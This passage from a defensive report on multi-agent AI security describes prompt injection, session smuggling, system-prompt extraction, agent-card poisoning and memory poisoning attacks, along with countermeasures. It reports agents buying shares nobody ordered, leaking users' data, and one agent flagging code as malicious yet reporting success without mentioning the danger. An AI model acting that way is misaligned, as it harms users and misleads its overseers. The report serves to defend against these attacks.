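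Five models, three database sizes and two versions of each text give 30 pairs of results, each with and without an orchestrator. The attack succeeded more often with the orchestrator in 23 pairs, less often in 5, and equally often in 2. Many of the differences were small, but with GPT-4.1 and an unknown layout, the success rate rose from between 1 in 167 and 1 in 250 without an orchestrator to between 1 in 42 and 1 in 63 with one. When the layout was unknown, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked less often with an orchestrator at every database size. On balance, the orchestrator seems to have helped the attacker, though the paper does not establish why.

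A further experiment in the system with email shows how one agent can weaken another's defences. The researchers combined the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the most vulnerable, GPT-4.1-mini. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents, the attack succeeded in between one in 16 and one in 6 runs, close to the rate for GPT-4.1-mini alone. With the roles reversed, it never succeeded in four of the six conditions, and in the other two it succeeded in at most one in 84 runs.

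Naik and colleagues traced this to paraphrasing. GPT-4.1-mini reworded the planted text before passing it on, and the new wording hid the instruction's purpose. The orchestrator received only what looked like a reply from its own database agent. A network should therefore have its most resistant model where outside text enters, and an organisation should not save money on the agents that read emails and tickets in order to spend it on a strong orchestrator.

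### Signs of an attack and limits of the study

The attacks reduced accuracy even when they failed to extract data. With planted text in the medium-sized database and a known layout, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the user's ordinary questions fell from 98% to 63.4%. With the largest database, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 100% to 78.2%, although it leaked no data in those runs. If staff report that the assistant has started giving odd answers to simple questions, an attack may be the cause, and someone should check the entries it read.

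The access control worked in every run, in that the database agent opened the private table only for a user allowed to see it. But the control could not take account of what the user had asked. Finding out which department an employee works in does not require social security numbers, so a rule that tied access to the question as well as the person would have blocked the retrieval. The notification agent would also email any address it received. A list of approved recipients, kept outside the model, would have stopped the numbers from leaving by email, but not from being copied into the public table.

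Naik and colleagues recommend monitors or filters at every step, including between agents, and a way to alert a person immediately. They did not test these measures. Their finding about paraphrasing suggests that a filter's position matters, because the suspicious wording may not appear in the database agent's replies. A filter would be more likely to detect it by checking each entry before the database agent reads it.

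The system was artificial. The researchers invented the employees, used only five questions, and put the attack text straight into the database without modelling how an attacker would get it there. All five models date from 2025, so the rates are not estimates for the models companies use now. The study's comparisons are more useful because they change one thing at a time and keep the rest of the system the same.

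### A hostile agent in a continuing conversation

In both the ServiceNow and OMNI-LEAK attacks, the attacker plants text in advance and can't adjust it as the attack unfolds. An attacker who controls an agent can respond to what happens, as Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated with an attack it calls agent session smuggling.

The attack depends on a useful feature of the A2A protocol: a remote agent may request more information before it finishes a task, as the supplier's agent could in the restaurant example. Both agents keep the conversation history, so each message can build on the last. A hostile remote agent can use the turns between the original request and the final answer to get data unrelated to the task.

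Unit 42 built two agents, a financial assistant that worked for a user and a hostile research assistant. The user asked for a briefing on AI market news, and the financial assistant passed the job to the research assistant, which replied with harmless-looking questions. Over several turns, the financial assistant disclosed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In a second demonstration, the research assistant's messages led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not ordered. The user still received the news summary and would have seen nothing else in an ordinary chat window.

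The financial assistant used its user's authority both times. The other agent would have passed an identity check, because it was the one the assistant meant to connect to. Palo Alto Networks recommends cryptographically signed agent cards, which make agents harder to impersonate, but acknowledges that they do not help if a trusted agent is compromised. The cards can also carry hostile instructions.

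According to Palo Alto Networks, the research "does not reveal any vulnerability in the A2A protocol itself". The company argues that any protocol that keeps a memory of the conversation could be abused in the same way if the agents trust each other by default. This seems fair, because the protocol delivered the messages to the right agents, and the financial assistant's developer was responsible for deciding what it could disclose and whether it could trade without asking. A buyer therefore learns little about a network's safety from a supplier's assurance that the network follows A2A.

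Palo Alto Networks had not seen the attack used outside its own tests, but considered the risk realistic because the attacker only has to persuade someone's agent to connect to a hostile one. The clinic would become more exposed once it connected to an outside laboratory.

Palo Alto Networks' top-rated defence is for a person to approve sensitive actions through a channel that the model cannot influence, such as a push notification or a fixed part of the application's screen. If the model wrote the approval request, a hostile agent might be able to affect the wording. Requiring approval would have given the user a chance to stop the share purchase. It would not have protected the earlier conversation, because the financial assistant disclosed that in ordinary replies, and few people would put up with approving every reply.

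The company suggests recording the purpose of the user's request at the start of the conversation and ending the session if the remote agent's messages drift from it. It reports no measurements of how well this works. Obvious detours, such as an instruction to buy shares during a request for news, should be easy to catch. A question about which companies the user has invested in is harder to catch, since a research assistant might reasonably ask this before writing a briefing.

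The clinic would face the same difficulty with the laboratory's agent. After receiving an order for a blood test, that agent might ask for the patient's date of birth, then current medication, then the reason for the referral. A laboratory could have a good reason for each question. The clinic would do better to list in advance the details a laboratory may have, and have a program enforce the list, than to rely on the front-desk agent to notice when the laboratory's agent is asking for too much.

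The activity log recorded all of it. In the first demonstration, there were 17 entries between the request for news and the answer, while an ordinary exchange would have had few or none. Palo Alto Networks therefore also suggests showing users their agent's activity in real time. Many users would ignore this, but an automatic check could flag a simple request that took an unusual number of turns.

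### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026. Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises the fuller report that followed on 3 November. The attackers had infected one engineer's computer in September through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to compromise two more employees' computers. On 29 October they began the theft from one of those two computers, using credentials stolen from the other employee. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

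Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) explains how the tool gave the attackers a way in or states whether it was an agent. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, calls the tool the only new element in the attack and says the other steps did not need a language model. The theft is a strong reason to list internal AI tools among the systems an intruder could use, but it is not a confirmed case of data taken through messages between agents.

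### The confused deputy with more than one agent

The agents in all three demonstrations were confused deputies. At Tymshare, a single program, the compiler, both took the user's file name and had permission to write to the directory. A network can split these roles between agents. At ServiceNow, one agent read the user's ticket and another could copy records. The second agent received the request from a fellow agent in an administrator's session. In OMNI-LEAK, the database agent could read the private table but could not send email, so the attack also needed the notification agent, which had no contact with the planted text. An agent in this position cannot protect itself by being careful about outside text, because the malicious request reaches it as an ordinary task from inside the network.

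David C's rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This would have blocked all three attacks. The ServiceNow user could not read other people's tickets, so an agent working on that user's ticket could not have read them either. Whoever wrote the entry in OMNI-LEAK's public table had no right to the private one. The hostile research assistant had no right to the user's conversation or brokerage account.

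To apply the rule in a network, every agent that acts on a text needs the identity of its original author, even after other agents have reworded it. GPT-4.1-mini's paraphrases show why the models cannot be relied on to pass on that identity. The software that carries the messages would have to attach it to the text and to anything an agent writes after reading the text.

The rule would also block legitimate work. An administrator might want an agent to read a user's ticket and then correct several records that the user cannot open. Hardy's capabilities could allow this, with the administrator giving the agent a capability for each record the job requires. The agent could then change only those records, whatever the user's ticket said.

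People rarely know which records a job requires. Someone who asks an assistant which department an employee works in does not name a table and may not know there are two. A program therefore has to work out, before the database agent reads an entry that a stranger could have written, that the question needs only the public table.

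## How an agent's instructions, memory and choices have been read or altered

An agent depends on its decision logic, such as its instructions and plan, to work out correctly which table a question needs. Someone who reads this logic can copy the network or plan an attack on it, and someone who alters the logic can change what the network does for other people, possibly for a long time.

The instructions of the clinic's front-desk agent might list the details a patient must give before the agent moves an appointment. A stranger who read the instructions could then find those details, though reading them would not expose any patient's chart. If the stranger could rewrite the instructions, the agent might stop asking for those details.

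### Extracting instructions through the final answer

In many networks a user sees only the last agent's answer, so the other agents' instructions seem well hidden. In *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack called MASLEAK could reveal them. The attacker knows only what the network is for, sends requests to the first agent and reads the final answers.

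An extraction succeeds only if the request reaches the target agent, the agent discloses its instructions, and every later agent passes those instructions along until they appear in the final answer. Wang and colleagues multiply the probabilities of these three steps to get the chance of success. If each were 90%, the attack would succeed 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. Older extraction methods, designed for a single model, focus on the second step. They scored below 0.1 out of 1 in these tests, while MASLEAK scored 0.74 with the same model.

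The researchers generated 810 networks of three to six agents for work in software, finance and medicine. The table shows average scores, where 1 is perfect recovery.

| Model | Number of agents | Layout | Similarity to an agent's role instructions | Role instructions recovered word for word | Tools | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
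| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The paper's abstract gives an 87% success rate for instructions. That figure matches the average similarity score for GPT-4o, the most vulnerable model, and is not the share of attacks that worked. The word-for-word column is a better guide to how often an attacker would get the real text.

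Wang and colleagues also attacked 20 applications on the platforms CrewAI and Coze, with overall scores of 0.79 and 0.81. They call these real-world applications, but they ran the CrewAI ones on their own machines and recruited doctoral students to build the Coze ones. The results show that the attack works on commercial platforms' software, but not how a company's own defences would have performed.

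In MASLEAK's networks, agents pass work along a fixed route. Many businesses instead use a coordinator, which picks one specialist agent for each request and may reword it before passing it on. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to get past such a coordinator and extract a chosen specialist's instructions. It succeeded in 62% to 89% of tests, depending on the kind of specialist, even though every specialist was explicitly told to refuse. The best earlier method never exceeded 28%. All the agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and when the researchers switched to other small models, the average fell to between 48% and 64%.

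Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested larger commercial models in *Just Ask*. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its instructions, and it disclosed all 6,973 tokens. Its subagents refused the same request at first, but disclosed theirs after the researchers had Claude Code try a more persuasive approach. The researchers compared one subagent's disclosed instructions with the text in Claude Code's installation files and found the same meaning in different words. Anyone who installed the program could already have found that text.

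Zheng and colleagues also report success with all 41 commercial models they tried. For most of these, they had no original text to compare with, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts and different methods produced similar answers. This is reasonable evidence, but a model that generated the same plausible, made-up instructions every time would also pass.

### What helps against extraction

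Telling a model to keep its instructions secret does little to protect them. In controlled tests on four leading models, Zheng and colleagues found that a simple order not to reveal the instructions reduced the quality of the extracted text by 6.0%, while a longer warning that described the known kinds of attack reduced it by 18.4%.

Wang and colleagues tried marking off the user's text with special symbols, repeating the agent's task after that text, and adding a warning about malicious users. With these measures, attackers recovered between 46% and 48% of role instructions word for word, down from 62%. The similarity score fell much less, from 0.76 to between 0.66 and 0.75, so attackers still got most of the meaning. Two detectors missed 82% and 72% of the attacks.

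Hiding more of the output is more promising. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model produce its reasoning, its tool calls and a final answer, then used a program to remove everything but the answer. An existing attack recovered less of the instructions after this filtering, and it did worse against long, structured instructions than against short ones. They then built a stronger attack that made up some of the loss, so filtering makes extraction harder but doesn't guarantee secrecy.

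Reading an agent's decision logic is a security problem as well as a commercial one, because attackers can use the stolen instructions in later attacks. The same researchers measured how much the instructions help by comparing the success of a later attack with and without them. They tested one chatbot and six agents that operate phones, websites and computers. On the agents, the instructions their method recovered were on average 30.5% more useful for later attacks than those recovered by earlier methods.

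Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper sets out the principle of open design, which holds that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. A clinic that uses agents should therefore write their instructions as if a stranger will read them, and leave out keys, passwords and patients' names. A rule about who may see a psychiatric note should be enforced by a program that checks each request, because knowing the rule then doesn't help anyone get around it.

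### Inferring the layout

A network's layout is also part of its decision logic. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) points out that an attacker who knows the layout can identify the agents that receive the most messages or connect other parts of the network. In *Agent Harness Distillation* (2026), the target also includes how a network assembles its context, uses tools and manages memory during a single task.

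MASLEAK works out the layout from the names of agents. *WebWeaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a filter for those names reduced its success to almost nothing. It also showed that an attacker who controls one agent can work out the layout without names. Agents with different roles write differently, and a program trained on messages from a similar network can guess which agent wrote each message. Its guesses had F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true answers they cover.

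Xiong and colleagues used those guesses, and a second model that filled in the gaps, to recover the links between agents with an F1 of 0.79 to 0.82, without getting any other agent to cooperate. When other agents did cooperate, they recovered the links perfectly on two of the four sets of tasks. The attacker needs to know which agents take part and to have collected labelled messages beforehand, which a partner organisation could do more easily than a stranger.

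Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion*, tested a defence in which agents also send decoy messages along links that the work does not need. This reduced the best available attack's F1 for recovering links from over 0.87 to 0.62. The network's answers changed very little, staying within the researchers' margin in all 18 combinations of model, layout and task. But an attacker could still recover much of the layout, and the decoy messages add to the cost of running the network. The tests used two small models, and the attacker already had the agents' messages. For the clinic, those messages would contain patients' data and matter far more than the layout.

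### Agent cards that attract the wrong tasks

A host agent may choose which remote agent should do a job based on how each agent describes itself in its card. One published way to alter a decision exploits this reliance and does not require access to the network's instructions.

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a test with a host and four dummy agents. One agent specialised in currency conversion, and another had a card that greatly exaggerated its abilities. When asked to convert pounds to dollars, the host's model identified the currency agent as the obvious fit but chose the one with the exaggerated card. In a real network, that agent would have received the task and any data sent with it. It could also have returned a slightly wrong exchange rate, which the user would have had little reason to question.

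Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes a simulation in which a user asked a host agent to book a hotel and supplied a name, travel dates and payment card details. The host had already collected every remote agent's card and put the full text of the cards into the model's context when planning the booking. Instructions hidden in one agent's card led the model to send the user's details to an outside address before passing the booking on as normal, so the user would still have got a room.

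Cohen, in *One Agent to Rule Them All*, blames the same design, in which the text of an outsider's card becomes part of the delegating agent's instructions. These demonstrations do not include success rates. LevelBlue reports one question put to one model, and Keysight sells a product that simulates the attack. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, which is enough reason to prevent it, but not how often it would succeed against a current model.

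The basic defence is to treat a card's description as data. A model may still follow instructions in text labelled as untrusted, so it is safer to keep the description away from the model altogether. A member of the clinic's staff could read the laboratory's card once and, if they approve it, enter "blood tests" next to the laboratory's name in the clinic's own list. A program would then send blood tests there, regardless of the descriptions on other cards. The clinic's agents could no longer find new partners by themselves, but the clinic has little need for that.

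LevelBlue's scenario starts with an attacker who takes over an agent that the host already uses and rewrites its card. The host should therefore keep a copy of the card it approved and, if the card changes, stop using the agent until someone has reviewed the new version. A signature can show who issued a card, but a signed description can still be false. A2A did not require signatures as of version 0.3, according to Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol*.

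Neither LevelBlue nor Keysight tested any of these measures. The clinic's list should help because a description cannot influence a model that never receives it. Keysight's host had a tool that could send data to any web address. Restricting that tool to a short list of permitted addresses would have blocked the transfer even after the model had followed the card's instructions.

### Instructions in a writable database

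An intruder can also change instructions where a company stores them. Staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use an internal assistant called Lilli to search documents and discuss client work. The security company CodeWall reports in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that it gained read and write access to Lilli's database on 28 February 2026. It got in through a web address that required no login and had a SQL injection flaw, an old weakness that parameterised queries can prevent.

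The database held millions of chat messages and Lilli's instructions. CodeWall counted 95 model configurations. It reports that an attacker could have rewritten the instructions with a single request, without changing any of Lilli's code. It does not report that it or anyone else did so.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that a researcher reported a vulnerability and that the firm fixed it within hours. McKinsey says its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement does not mention Lilli's instructions, so it does not confirm the claim that an outsider could have changed them. That claim comes from CodeWall, which sells this kind of testing.

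Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, argued in The Stack that the flaw was a conventional one that happened to reach an AI system. That seems right about how CodeWall got in. But the write access was unusual because an intruder could change the assistant's instructions, which could affect the advice it gave to everyone who used it rather than a single customer's record.

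CodeWall says a changed instruction leaves no log trail, but a database can record every change if its owner sets it up to do so. Organisations can store instructions the way they already store program code, in a system that preserves each version, records who made each change and requires a second person to approve it. The running agent system should be able to read the approved version but not write to it, and should check at start-up that the text it has loaded matches.

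If Lilli's web application had used a database account without permission to change the instructions, the flaw CodeWall describes could have exposed them but not altered them. This follows from how database permissions work. Restricting the account would not protect a working agent from a hostile email or agent card, which enters the model's context without changing the stored instructions.

### False entries in shared memory

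An agent's memory is harder to protect from tampering because the agent has to write to it. Unit 42's hostile research assistant used the memory of a single conversation. Memory shared by several agents can outlast the conversation, and an agent reading an entry may be unable to tell who caused another agent to write it.

Suppose a stranger's email leads the clinic's front-desk agent to save a note that a certain specialist now takes all referrals. A month later, the scheduling agent reads the note while handling another patient's request. It has never seen the email, so the note looks like something a colleague learned. The planted text in OMNI-LEAK's public table also has no effect until an agent reads it later.

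The software should therefore record which email or document each entry came from, who wrote that source, which agent saved the entry, and when. The scheduling agent could then use a stranger's note to recall that stranger's preferred appointment times, but not to decide where other patients go. If the clinic discovers a hostile email, it can find and delete every entry that came from it, including entries that other agents wrote after reading the original entry.

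Software has to attach the source to each memory entry, as it does for messages between agents, because a model may lose the source when it rewords the text. The OMNI-LEAK results support this approach, but they do not measure how many false memories source records would stop. A source record also can't show whether an entry is true. For example, a false referral rule saved by a doctor's account would still have a correct source label.

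### Orchestrators that follow a false report

An orchestrator changes its plan when something goes wrong. For example, if an agent reports that it cannot open a file, the orchestrator looks for another way to open it. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this behaviour with a web page or file that looks like an error report.

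The user asks the network to open the page. The agent that reads it passes the supposed error to the orchestrator, which treats it as a genuine report on the task, revises its plan and has another agent run the attacker's code. Each agent has done its own job, and the last one receives the attacker's request as an order from its orchestrator. Triedman and colleagues call the agents confused deputies, in Hardy's sense.

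The tests covered three software frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with up to four models each, and every combination of settings was run ten times. In the main test, which used a malicious web page, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs on average, depending on the orchestrator, compared with at most 1% for ordinary indirect prompt injection. The paper's averages are hard to reproduce from its figures for individual models. For the three AutoGen orchestrators, it reports averages of 58% to 64%, but a simple average of those figures gives 67% to 77%.

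A model's caution when asked directly was a poor guide to how a network built on it would behave. GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when a user openly requested it, but networks built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the web-page attacks. In some runs, a programming agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning next to it, but then reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the danger. The orchestrator then ordered the programming agent to run the code.

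On CrewAI, Triedman and colleagues also used the attack to take data, planting instructions to collect the user's personal details and send them out. With GPT-4o in every role, this worked in 37% of runs when the instructions were in a local file and 27% when they were on a web page. It worked less often than the attack that only ran code, and they suggest the extra steps made it harder.

All four models, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 families, date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about a network built today. The design weakness may outlast these models, because an orchestrator must act on some error reports to be useful.

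A program can check each new plan against the user's original request. For example, summarising a file requires an agent to read it but not to run it. The program could list the permitted kinds of action before any agent opens the file, and stop for approval if the plan later includes another kind. This would have caught the attacks that Triedman and colleagues describe, provided the program made its list without reading the attacker's text.

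They did not test such a check or any other defence, but they warn that defences might block the changes of plan that complex tasks require. A strict list would suit the clinic because moving a check-up takes the same few steps every time. A research assistant that has to navigate unfamiliar websites would need many more exceptions, each of which would give an attacker some opportunity.

Triedman and colleagues distinguish between the content agents handle and the status reports that guide the work. Another precaution, based on this distinction, is to send the two separately. The program that opens a file can report to the orchestrator whether it opened, so that the orchestrator treats an error message inside the file as part of the file's text.

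### Why altered decisions are harder to notice

To check for data theft, an organisation can search for specific data, such as the employees' social security numbers in OMNI-LEAK or chart numbers in a clinic's outgoing mail. An altered decision leaves nothing comparable to search for, because the agent uses its usual tools and may well have had a good reason to choose differently.

The user often still gets what they asked for. Keysight's traveller would have received a booking, and an exchange rate that is wrong by a fraction of a cent looks normal. Language models' choices also vary from one run to the next, so a single odd choice is weak evidence of tampering.

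Suppose the clinic in the example of the false note about referrals normally sends a quarter of its patients to each of four specialists, and the note raises one specialist's share to 40%. After 20 referrals, that specialist would have about 8 patients instead of the usual 5. Chance alone would produce 8 or more about one time in ten, so nobody would have good grounds for suspicion. After 100 referrals, the specialist would have about 40 patients, a number that chance alone would reach less than once in a thousand times. By then, about 15 patients would have gone to the wrong specialist.

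The clinic can find some changes much sooner by examining the agent's decision logic. Comparing an agent's instructions with the approved version reveals an alteration before the first referral. That comparison would not detect a false memory, so staff would also have to check which memory entries the agent read before it chose a specialist, and where those entries came from.

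## Establishing which agent is asking, and for whom

To trace a memory entry or a chart request to its source, the clinic needs reliable proof of which agent made it. When the records agent receives a question about a patient, the program that runs it has to establish which agent is calling, what software that agent runs and who operates it, and which principal it is acting for before opening the chart. Each of these has to be checked separately, because the genuine front-desk agent could be running tampered software or acting for someone who has no right to the chart.

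Ordinary code has to check which agent is asking, and for whom, because a language model that reads a message beginning "this is the front desk" has no way to verify the statement.

### Keys, certificates and signed cards

The clinic could give all four agents the same secret key to send with every request. This takes little effort, and most software supports it. But the key proves only that the caller has it, so the records agent can't tell the front-desk agent from the messaging agent. If the key leaks, the clinic has to replace it everywhere at once.

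With a separate key for each agent, the log shows whose key opened a chart, and the clinic can cancel one key without stopping the other three agents. But anyone who copies a key can still use it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls fixed keys "an antipattern for agent identity" because they convey no identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. The proposal comes from engineers at six companies, including OpenAI, Okta and Amazon Web Services. Their criticism is fair, but a small clinic whose four agents now share one key would gain a lot from separate keys and could switch quickly.

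Fixed keys remain common. *IETF AIMS*, by IAMDevBox, cites an analysis of over 5,200 open-source MCP servers, 53% of which relied on fixed keys. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard under which an authorisation server issues tokens that give a program limited access. The shares may differ among servers that businesses run privately.

Mutual TLS lets two agents prove their identities to each other without sending a secret. In ordinary TLS, the encryption that protects secure websites, usually only the website proves its identity. In mutual TLS, both sides do. Each agent holds a private key and a certificate that links the matching public key to its name. When two agents connect, each proves that it holds its private key without revealing it, so an eavesdropper can't capture anything that would let them impersonate either agent later.

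This works well for direct connections, but many networks put a gateway between agents, which ends one encrypted connection and opens another. The records agent would then have proof that the gateway was calling, but no proof that the request came from the front-desk agent. The front-desk agent can provide that proof by signing each request with its private key. Because someone could capture a signed request and send it again, the signed part usually includes an expiry time, the intended recipient and a number that works only once.

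Certificates and signing keys are only as trustworthy as the process that issues them. A workload identity is a credential that an issuing service gives a running program, or workload, when it starts. The service examines evidence about the program, such as which version of the software is running and on which machine. If the evidence meets the clinic's rules, the service issues a credential that expires soon and renews it automatically. If a credential lasts an hour, a thief who copies it can use it for at most an hour. SPIFFE, a widely used standard for workload identity, already issues credentials this way.

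The clinic would have to run or buy the issuing service and protect it, because an intruder who controlled it could create any identity. The evidence may also be incomplete, because Kasselman and colleagues do not require any particular check. A check of the program's files, for example, would not detect instructions that an intruder had changed in a separate database. Automatic renewal can also let a forgotten agent keep its access, so the clinic should set the service to renew credentials only for agents that have a current owner in the inventory.

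When an agent belongs to another organisation, the clinic may start with the agent's signed card. Agentic AI Foundation material on A2A describes the process. The issuer puts the card into a standard form, with fixed ordering and spacing, and signs it with a private key. The host puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the issuer's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the card's content.

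The signature includes an address where the host can fetch the public key, but a forger could supply an address too. As *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains, the host's operator has to decide which issuers to accept and how to get their keys. A card is also a description that an agent hands out to others, so anyone who can download the laboratory's signed card can show it to the clinic. Having the card therefore does not prove that the caller is the laboratory.

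Agent cards are also not yet a dependable way to identify partners. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found that 65 organisations had published a card by August, but that a program following the standard could read only ten of those cards.

| Method | Which agent is calling? | Which software and operator? | For which principal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | Any holder of the key | Not established | Not established |
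| Separate key per agent | Established unless someone has copied the key | Not established | Not established |
| Mutual TLS | Established on a direct connection | Depends on the checks behind the certificate | Not established |
| Short-lived workload identity | Established | Established as far as the issuer checked | Not established |
| Signed agent card | Not established | Shows who signed the description | Not established |

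### One request, from the front desk to the chart

The records agent cannot learn from any of these methods whom the front-desk agent is acting for. To show this, the front-desk agent needs an access token that identifies both itself and the user. The OAuth tokens that Kasselman and colleagues recommend have separate fields for the agent and the user, a separation that Hardy's compiler lacked. The service that receives the token must consider both fields.

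Suppose a patient called Ana emails the clinic to move her check-up, and the front-desk agent needs to know whether she should have a blood test first.

| Step | What the clinic's software checks | What this proves |
|---|---|---|
| An email arrives from Ana's address | The sender's address | Very little, because a forger can copy an address or a thief can use her account |
| Ana logs in to the patient portal and approves the request | Her passkey, a login credential stored on her device | Ana wants the clinic to move her appointment |
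| The front-desk agent requests a token | The agent's own credential and Ana's approval | This agent may act for Ana |
| The front-desk agent calls the records agent | Both agents' certificates, and the token's signature, expiry time, recipient and two names | The call comes from the front-desk agent, acting for Ana |
| The records agent queries the chart database | The records agent's credential and a new token that still names Ana | The records agent is making the query in connection with Ana's request |

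Under the proposal, the authorisation server has to confirm the approval itself, and a click in the agent's own chat window does not count. A model therefore can't get a token by wrongly reporting that Ana agreed. Logging in adds a step for the patient, and the clinic doesn't have to require it from someone who only wants to know the opening hours.

In the last step, the records agent exchanges the front-desk agent's token for a new one. Kasselman and colleagues warn against letting tools forward the tokens they receive, since every program that handles a token could leak or misuse it. The records agent can also use the exchange to narrow the authority it passes on.

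When the scheduling agent looks for double bookings every night, it acts for the clinic rather than a patient, so its token should identify the agent itself. The records agent can then apply the rules for that job. If the scheduling agent reused the token of whichever patient had written last, the log would show that patient asking for other people's details.

The laboratory has its own authorisation server, which does not automatically accept the clinic's tokens. The front-desk agent would exchange its token for a signed statement from the clinic's server and present that to the laboratory's server, which would issue a token for use at the laboratory. Both organisations must first agree to trust each other's servers. The statement should contain only the identity details the laboratory needs, because even a patient's name in a token reveals that the person is having a test.

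### What MCP and A2A require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorisation optional, so a server that accepts requests from anyone still complies with it (*Authorization*, 2026). Servers reached over the web should follow the specification's OAuth rules if they support authorisation. Servers that run locally and exchange text directly with the host program should instead take their credentials from the environment they run in.

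Once a web server adopts the rules, several of them are mandatory. The client, the part of the agent's software that connects to the server, must name that server when it requests a token and send the token with every request. The server must reject any token not meant for it and never pass a token on. If the clinic connected to a dishonest calendar server, that server could not use the token it received to open charts, because the chart server would reject it.

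Other protections are weaker. Authorisation servers should identify themselves in their responses so that a client can detect a response from the wrong server. This is not yet required, but the maintainers expect to make it mandatory in a later version. The tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who has one can use it. A client's identifier can be a web address that describes the application, so two agents built on the same application may look identical to the server.

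A2A keeps identity out of the message. The agent card lists the ways a caller can authenticate, such as OAuth or an API key, and the caller sends its credentials alongside the message, usually in the web request's headers. According to Cybersecurity Notes, a summary of the protocol's security guidance, the receiving agent should check credentials on every request, and the caller should check the receiving agent's certificate. If a card contains sensitive details, only callers that use mutual TLS should be able to get it.

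According to *A2A Protocol*, signing the card is still optional and delegation is unfinished work. The protocol's flexibility lets companies keep their existing login systems, but it also means that a network where all agents share one API key could comply. A buyer should therefore ask which login method a supplier uses and whether the supplier requires signatures.

Louck, Stulman and Dvir's November 2025 comparison of agent protocols illustrates the danger of optional checks. They tested implementations of CORAL and ACP for 14 kinds of vulnerability and assessed A2A from published literature. CORAL had a sound design, but its gateway failed to authenticate and authorise callers properly. ACP let developers leave out message signatures, which led to serious flaws in integrity and confidentiality. Because the researchers did not run A2A, and it has since reached version 1.0, their study is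 better evidence about the danger of optional signatures than about A2A's current security.

Earlier in 2025, the same researchers proposed seven changes to how A2A handles sensitive data such as payment details and identity documents. These included short-lived tokens, narrower permissions, explicit consent and sending the data directly from the user to the service that needs it. Direct transfer gives the strongest protection, because an agent cannot disclose data it never receives. Ana could enter her insurance number on the laboratory's own form, and the clinic's agents would learn only that she had done so.

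Cards can reveal too much, since every agent that finds one sees the full list of skills. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, would let an agent show each caller only the relevant parts of its card and prove that they are genuine. The draft also criticises A2A for not verifying identity cryptographically, though A2A's optional signatures partly address this. That version of the draft expired in September 2026.

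### Work at NIST and the IETF

Two bodies are developing standards for how agents should prove their identity, but neither had finished one by late 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began in February with a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how organisations identify, authorise and audit agents and limit prompt injection.

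The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a NIST talk in November. NIST plans to use the responses in a project that demonstrates how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents. On 27 October it also published a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In September, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover online services generally, but agents that rely on bearer tokens need the same protection.

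The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. By 9 September, its working group on workload identity, WIMSE, had adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a group draft. The group will work on this draft, which may still change a great deal.

At a June meeting recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Pieter Kasselman argued that the field has to solve identity before it can reason about authorisation. He added that agents are software, so developers can reuse existing standards. Most people who commented on the proposal at the IETF's July meeting supported it. One opposed adoption at that stage because he thought it confused definitions, and another participant doubted that every agent counts as a workload. This doubt matters for small organisations, whose agents may have only an identifier and a password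 from a software supplier.

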